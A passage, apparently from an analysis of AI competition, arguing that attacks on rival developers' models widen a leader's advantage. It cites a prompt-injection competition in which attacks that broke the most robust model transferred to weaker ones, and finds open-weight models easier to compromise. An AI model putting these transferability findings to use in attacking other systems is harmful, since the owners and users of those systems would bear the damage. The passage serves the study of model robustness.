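Flaws widen the lead if followers attack even though defending takes less than k times as much compute as attacking. They can widen it much more if the leader attacks too. By the same reasoning, a leader that spends a share v of its compute on attacks forces the follower to spend a share v × d × k of its own on defense. At d = 5 and k = 10, attacks using 1% of the leader's compute would take up half of the follower's.

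Followers' models may also be easier targets. Davies found open-weight models 15 times as easy to compromise as closed ones. In the prompt-injection competition, the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A leader that tests its own well-defended model may therefore find attacks that also work on its followers' models, while a follower that tests its own weaker model may find few that work on the leader's.
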